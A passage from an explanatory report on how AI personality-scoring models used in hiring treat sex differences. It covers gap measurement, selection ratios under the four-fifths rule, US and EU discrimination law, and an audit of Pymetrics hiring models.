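A developer could extend the questionnaire check on local applicants suggested earlier by asking a friend or relative to rate each applicant on the same items, and by running the model on the applicants' recordings or writing. They could then compare the gap between women and men in the applicants' own answers, the friends' and relatives' ratings, and the model's predictions for every Big Five trait and facet.

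The gaps should be measured in scale points, because weak models inflate Cohen's d. The output gap should be zero under demographic parity, equal to the trait gap in a calibrated model that uses sex, and in between in a model that ignores sex and responds only to the trait. An output gap that is larger than the trait gap, or runs the other way, is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy or parity. Someone who asks only that a model ignore sex might tolerate such a gap, but it would still mean that the model was scoring something else as the trait. GPT-4's agreeableness gap would fall between zero and the trait gap only if its scores varied about a sixth as much as the self-reports did.

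The test is less decisive where self-reports and informant ratings disagree. In Löckenhoff's data, both showed an anxiety gap of 0.38, so a model with no anxiety gap, or one twice as large, would clearly disagree with the people who know the applicants best. For agreeableness, the gap was 0.45 in self-reports and 0.25 in informant ratings, so a model with a gap of 0.35 could be right.

The developer should also score each text twice, once with a note that the writer is a woman and once with a note that the writer is a man. Any change in the score comes from the stated sex alone. This helps distinguish a model whose scores depend on the stated sex from one that makes errors because of how women write.

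The test needs more people than most studies have had. If r is the correlation between the model's scores and the self-reports within each sex, and the sexes are equally represented, the standard error of the difference between the two standardized gaps is roughly

(2 / √N) × √(2 × (1 − r))

When r is 0.30, a developer needs about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy of 0.20 standard deviations. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) has 555 interviews with self-reports, which gives the same chance of detecting a discrepancy of about 0.28. Informant reports are scarcer. Peters and Matz had friends' ratings for only 68 of their 1,000 users, so a comparison with those ratings would have missed most discrepancies smaller than about half a standard deviation.

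## What happens, and what the law allows, when the output decides who is hired

A company that scores applicants on a trait usually sets a cut-off to decide whom to interview, so a gap between women's and men's average scores becomes a difference in the share of each sex that gets through. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, their scores follow bell curves, and the gap is 0.40 standard deviations. If the company interviews everyone above the overall median, it interviews about 58% of the higher-scoring sex and 42% of the other. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a selection ratio of 0.73.

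A stricter cut-off lowers the ratio. Write c for the cut-off, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages. Then

selection ratio = (1 − Φ(c + d/2)) / (1 − Φ(c − d/2))

The table applies this to several output gaps from earlier sections. In each case the true gap in the trait is 0.40.

| Score the employer uses | Output gap (d) | Ratio, top half pass | Ratio, top tenth pass |
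|---|---|---|---|
| Video model that ignores sex | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Questionnaire, ignoring sex | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The true trait | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Video model that uses sex and explains 16% of the variance | 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

In the last row, about 18% of one sex and 2% of the other reach the top tenth. The first two rows show that a more accurate measure can produce a worse ratio. The questionnaire picks up more of the real difference than the video does.

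Under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is less than 0.80 of another's. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that the difference should also be statistically significant. The largest gap between the sexes' average scores that keeps the ratio at or above 0.80 is about 0.28 standard deviations when half the applicants pass, and only 0.13 when a tenth do. The interview label in First Impressions has a gap of about 0.14, which most psychologists would call trivial, but it would narrowly fail the four-fifths threshold if an employer invited the top tenth.

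Small employers will rarely fail the significance test. With 50 women and 50 men, a gap of 0.40 would put about seven of one sex and three of the other in the top tenth, a split that chance alone could easily produce. A difference of this size becomes significant at roughly 300 applicants.

### Whether the trait matters for the job

An employer could defend a low ratio by saying that the trait makes people better at the work. For most of the Big Five, that defence is weak. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and put the correlation between conscientiousness questionnaires and job performance at 0.19. The correlations for the other four traits were about 0.10 or lower. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, reached 0.42. (These are averages across many jobs, and extraversion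 probably matters more in sales than in accounting.)

If extraversion correlates with performance at 0.10, and sex is related to performance only through extraversion, a gap of 0.40 in extraversion implies a gap of 0.04 in performance. An employer who could rank applicants by future performance and select the top tenth would have a selection ratio of about 0.93. Ranking them by extraversion instead gives 0.49. So even if the trait gap is entirely real, selecting on the trait favours one sex far more than the difference in performance would justify.

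The employer gains little in return. People in the top tenth on the questionnaire would perform about 0.18 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If the employer instead uses a video signal that correlates 0.4 with the trait and is otherwise unrelated to performance, the advantage falls to 0.07.

Personality is more closely linked to pay. *Too competitive to care?* (Buser, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Christopher Flinn and colleagues in which differences in the Big Five explain around 19% of the gender wage gap. Women score higher on agreeableness and neuroticism, both of which predict lower income.

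Buser measured many more traits in a representative Dutch panel, including competitiveness, altruism and "willingness to play dirty". He first estimated the gap between women and men of the same age and education, β, and then the gap that remained among people with the same traits, β̃:

share explained = (|β| − |β̃|) / |β|

Men are more likely than similar women to be managers, and Buser estimates that the traits explain 55% of the difference, after a correction for measurement error. If the difference were 10 percentage points, for example, it would fall to 4.5 points once the traits were held constant. The traits explain 48% of the difference for caring and teaching jobs, and about 60% of the difference in income among single people.

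These results are correlational, as Buser stresses, and higher pay isn't the same as better work. An agreeable employee may earn less because she bargains less hard. Still, the results matter for models that learn from a company's existing staff. If most of the company's managers are men who became managers partly by being competitive, the model will learn to favour competitive applicants, whether or not those applicants manage people well.

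### Using sex as a predictor

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. The Supreme Court applied it to an accurate group average in *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's water and power department made female employees pay almost 15% more into the pension fund than men on the same salary, because women on average live longer and so collect their pensions for longer. The Court accepted this difference but ruled against the department, because many women don't outlive the average man and the law protects individuals.

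The same objection applies to Kelley's formula when it uses separate averages for women and men. In the running example, it gave a woman 3.58 and a man 3.34 for the same video reading. If the cut-off is 3.50, the man misses an interview because of how extraverted other men are. The employer can't answer him by proving that its statistics are right. Title VII has an exception for jobs where a person's sex is reasonably necessary to the business, but courts read it narrowly, and a modest difference in average extraversion would fall far short of that standard. The Wisconsin ruling on separate risk tools doesn't help the employer either, because it concerned criminal sentencing.

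The European Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance in the *Test-Achats* case (2011). An EU directive had let insurers charge women and men different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down that exemption, effective December 2012, so insurers could no longer charge young women less than young men for car insurance. Its reasoning was narrower than *Manhart*'s. The court held that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal premiums. The case did not concern hiring, but EU employment law separately bans direct sex discrimination.

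Both courts dealt with institutions that openly recorded people's sex. A video model may detect a male voice and lower the score without anyone having programmed it to. American courts usually test for discrimination by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the person's sex had been different. The audits described earlier come close to answering that question because they change only an applicant's apparent sex. An applicant with such evidence would still face an employer who says it didn't know about the adjustment and didn't intend to discriminate. The applicant's lawyers would probably also argue that the model's results are themselves unlawful, which requires a different legal theory.

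### Adjusting scores or labels by sex

Federal law also limits how an employer can close the gap. In the 1980s, many American state employment offices reported aptitude scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group. Congress ended the practice in 1991 by adding section 703(l) to Title VII. The section bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

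This clearly rules out matching applicants by rank within each sex. It probably also rules out standardising each applicant's features against those of others of the same sex, since the applicant's sex then changes the score. Rescaling the training labels is a harder case, because the developers change the scores of people in old recordings, none of whom is applying for the job, and the finished model scores every applicant with the same formula.

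A developer could say that this is ordinary test design. Test designers have always chosen which questions to include, and nobody thinks that dropping a question alters an applicant's results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. But the Court held that the city of New Haven could not throw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done better.

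The argument against rescaling is that it can have the effect Congress prohibited. In the earlier example, rescaling the labels raises the scores of clearly male speakers by 0.04 relative to those of clearly female ones. An employer could get the same ranking by training on the original labels and adding 0.04 to every man's score, which section 703(l) forbids. The only difference is that the rescaled model infers each applicant's sex instead of being given it.

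The courts don't seem to have settled whether section 703(l) covers rescaled labels. Its wording favours the developer, since it refers to the scores and results of tests, but its purpose favours the applicant who lost points. Showing that the raters were biased would not obviously help the developer, because the section has no exception for adjustments that correct an error. A developer who has evidence of biased raters would be safer collecting better labels than rescaling the old ones.

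The current federal government would probably take the applicant's side. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It cites a 2011 appeals court decision that extended the reasoning in *Ricci* to sex. If judges accept that view, removing features from a model to equalise women's and men's scores could also be risky.

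Employers have also lost a legal defence. In 1979, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and employers who relied on them in good faith had a defence if sued. According to *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable, the agency withdrew both the guidelines and the defence in the summer of 2026.

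European law is somewhat more permissive. EU countries may let an employer prefer the under-represented sex when two candidates are equally qualified, provided it still considers each candidate individually. It's doubtful that this tie-breaking rule would cover a model that automatically adjusts everyone's score.

### When an unequal result is itself unlawful

Employers can break Title VII without using sex or meaning to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Lawyers call this basis for liability disparate impact. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact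 Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*, by the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer, gives the example of a company that requires employees to lift 100 pounds. The requirement will exclude more women than men, so the company needs to show that the job demands it.

Since 1991 the statute has set out three steps. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal result. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

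A company might use a model that ignores sex to score applicants for an accounting job on extraversion from video, then interview the top tenth. Its ratio would be 0.75, so an applicant could easily meet the first step if enough people had applied. At the second, the company would need some reason to think that extraverts make better accountants. At the third, the applicant could propose a structured interview, which predicts performance much better, but would have to show that it also produces a smaller gap between women and men. The company could object that structured interviews cost more.

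The difficulty of the second and third steps depends on whose reading of the statute prevails. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact should produce a study of the test's validity. For a study that correlates scores with performance, the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation.

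In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, it called that requirement unlawful. The government's lawyers argue that almost every hiring practice has an unequal effect on some group, so a demanding standard pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. They would treat aptitude tests and similar procedures as job-related unless they have no plausible connection to the job, and would accept an alternative only if it served the employer just as well, including on cost. Under this reading, the accounting firm might win by saying that outgoing accountants are good with clients.

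The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. It treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate, yet the workers in *Griggs* won even though the lower courts had found no such intent. The government's lawyers reply that the company's history of segregation made intent a serious possibility. The opinion's constitutional argument is also weaker for sex than for race, because most of the cases it relies on concern race and courts have traditionally allowed the government more latitude to classify people by sex.

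The opinion doesn't change the statute. Applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, as the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, an article from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. But an executive order in 2025 had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop enforcing the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that one EEOC commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, objected to the agency's retreat, saying that employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased.

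The Uniform Guidelines are also being withdrawn. In July 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its version in November, effective January 2027. The plan went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The four-fifths ratio will still be useful for comparing selection rates even if it loses its official status.

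### Europe's rules for recruitment software

EU law's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. If a neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employer who relied on a trait with a correlation of 0.10 might struggle to show that doing so was necessary.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. As Bommasani and colleagues note, the Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Developers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Employers that use such a system must tell applicants. The Act exempts some minor uses, but not systems that profile people, and a program that infers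 personality almost certainly counts as profiling.

None of this settles whether a model should reproduce a sex difference. The Act does not require a particular selection ratio and has no rule on whether labels should keep their original sex difference.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should check the amendments before planning around the original date. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned software that infers emotions from faces or voices in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. A program that scores neuroticism by detecting anxiety in an applicant's voice may fall under the ban, even though neuroticism is a trait rather than an emotion.

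### An audit of hiring models in use

Almost all the models discussed so far come from research projects. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from Pymetrics, a company whose models employers used in hiring. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measure qualities such as risk-taking, trust, altruism and planning. For each client, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the Pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended everyone who scored above 0.5. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

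Earlier research by pymetrics itself pooled all applications and found no group below the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but not when they examined each position separately. About 10.6% of positions showed an adverse impact on black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%.

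Pooling data from different jobs can hide gaps between men and women because opposite gaps cancel out. Suppose one job's model recommends 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and another's recommends 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. In each job, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and the researchers warn that the city's official example appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

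The pymetrics models showed much less disparity by sex than by race. Overall, they recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men. They had an adverse impact on women in 17 individual positions, 1.75% of those with enough data, and on men in one. Those 17 positions received 0.56% of women's applications. If the models for those positions had recommended women at the same rate as men, about 1,200 more applications from women would have passed.

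A company can deploy hiring models on a large scale without a large sex difference in who passes. It's less clear why Pymetrics succeeded. It tried to remove group differences from each model before releasing it, but its games may also have produced small differences to begin with. The games did not measure the Big Five, and no model used applicants' faces or voices. Applicants' sex was missing from 52% of the records. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't say whether equal pass rates made the models worse at picking good workers.

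The lenient cut-off matters too. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position, and at that rate a gap of up to 0.33 standard deviations between two groups' average scores satisfies the four-fifths rule. If an employer took only the top tenth of the same scores, a gap of 0.33 would give a ratio of about 0.55 between the groups' selection rates. Some pymetrics clients sorted applicants into finer bands, such as "highly recommend", but the audit did not test for gaps at those higher cut-offs.

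The records are also relevant to the worry that a model's errors will repeatedly affect the same people. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared the same model. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce.
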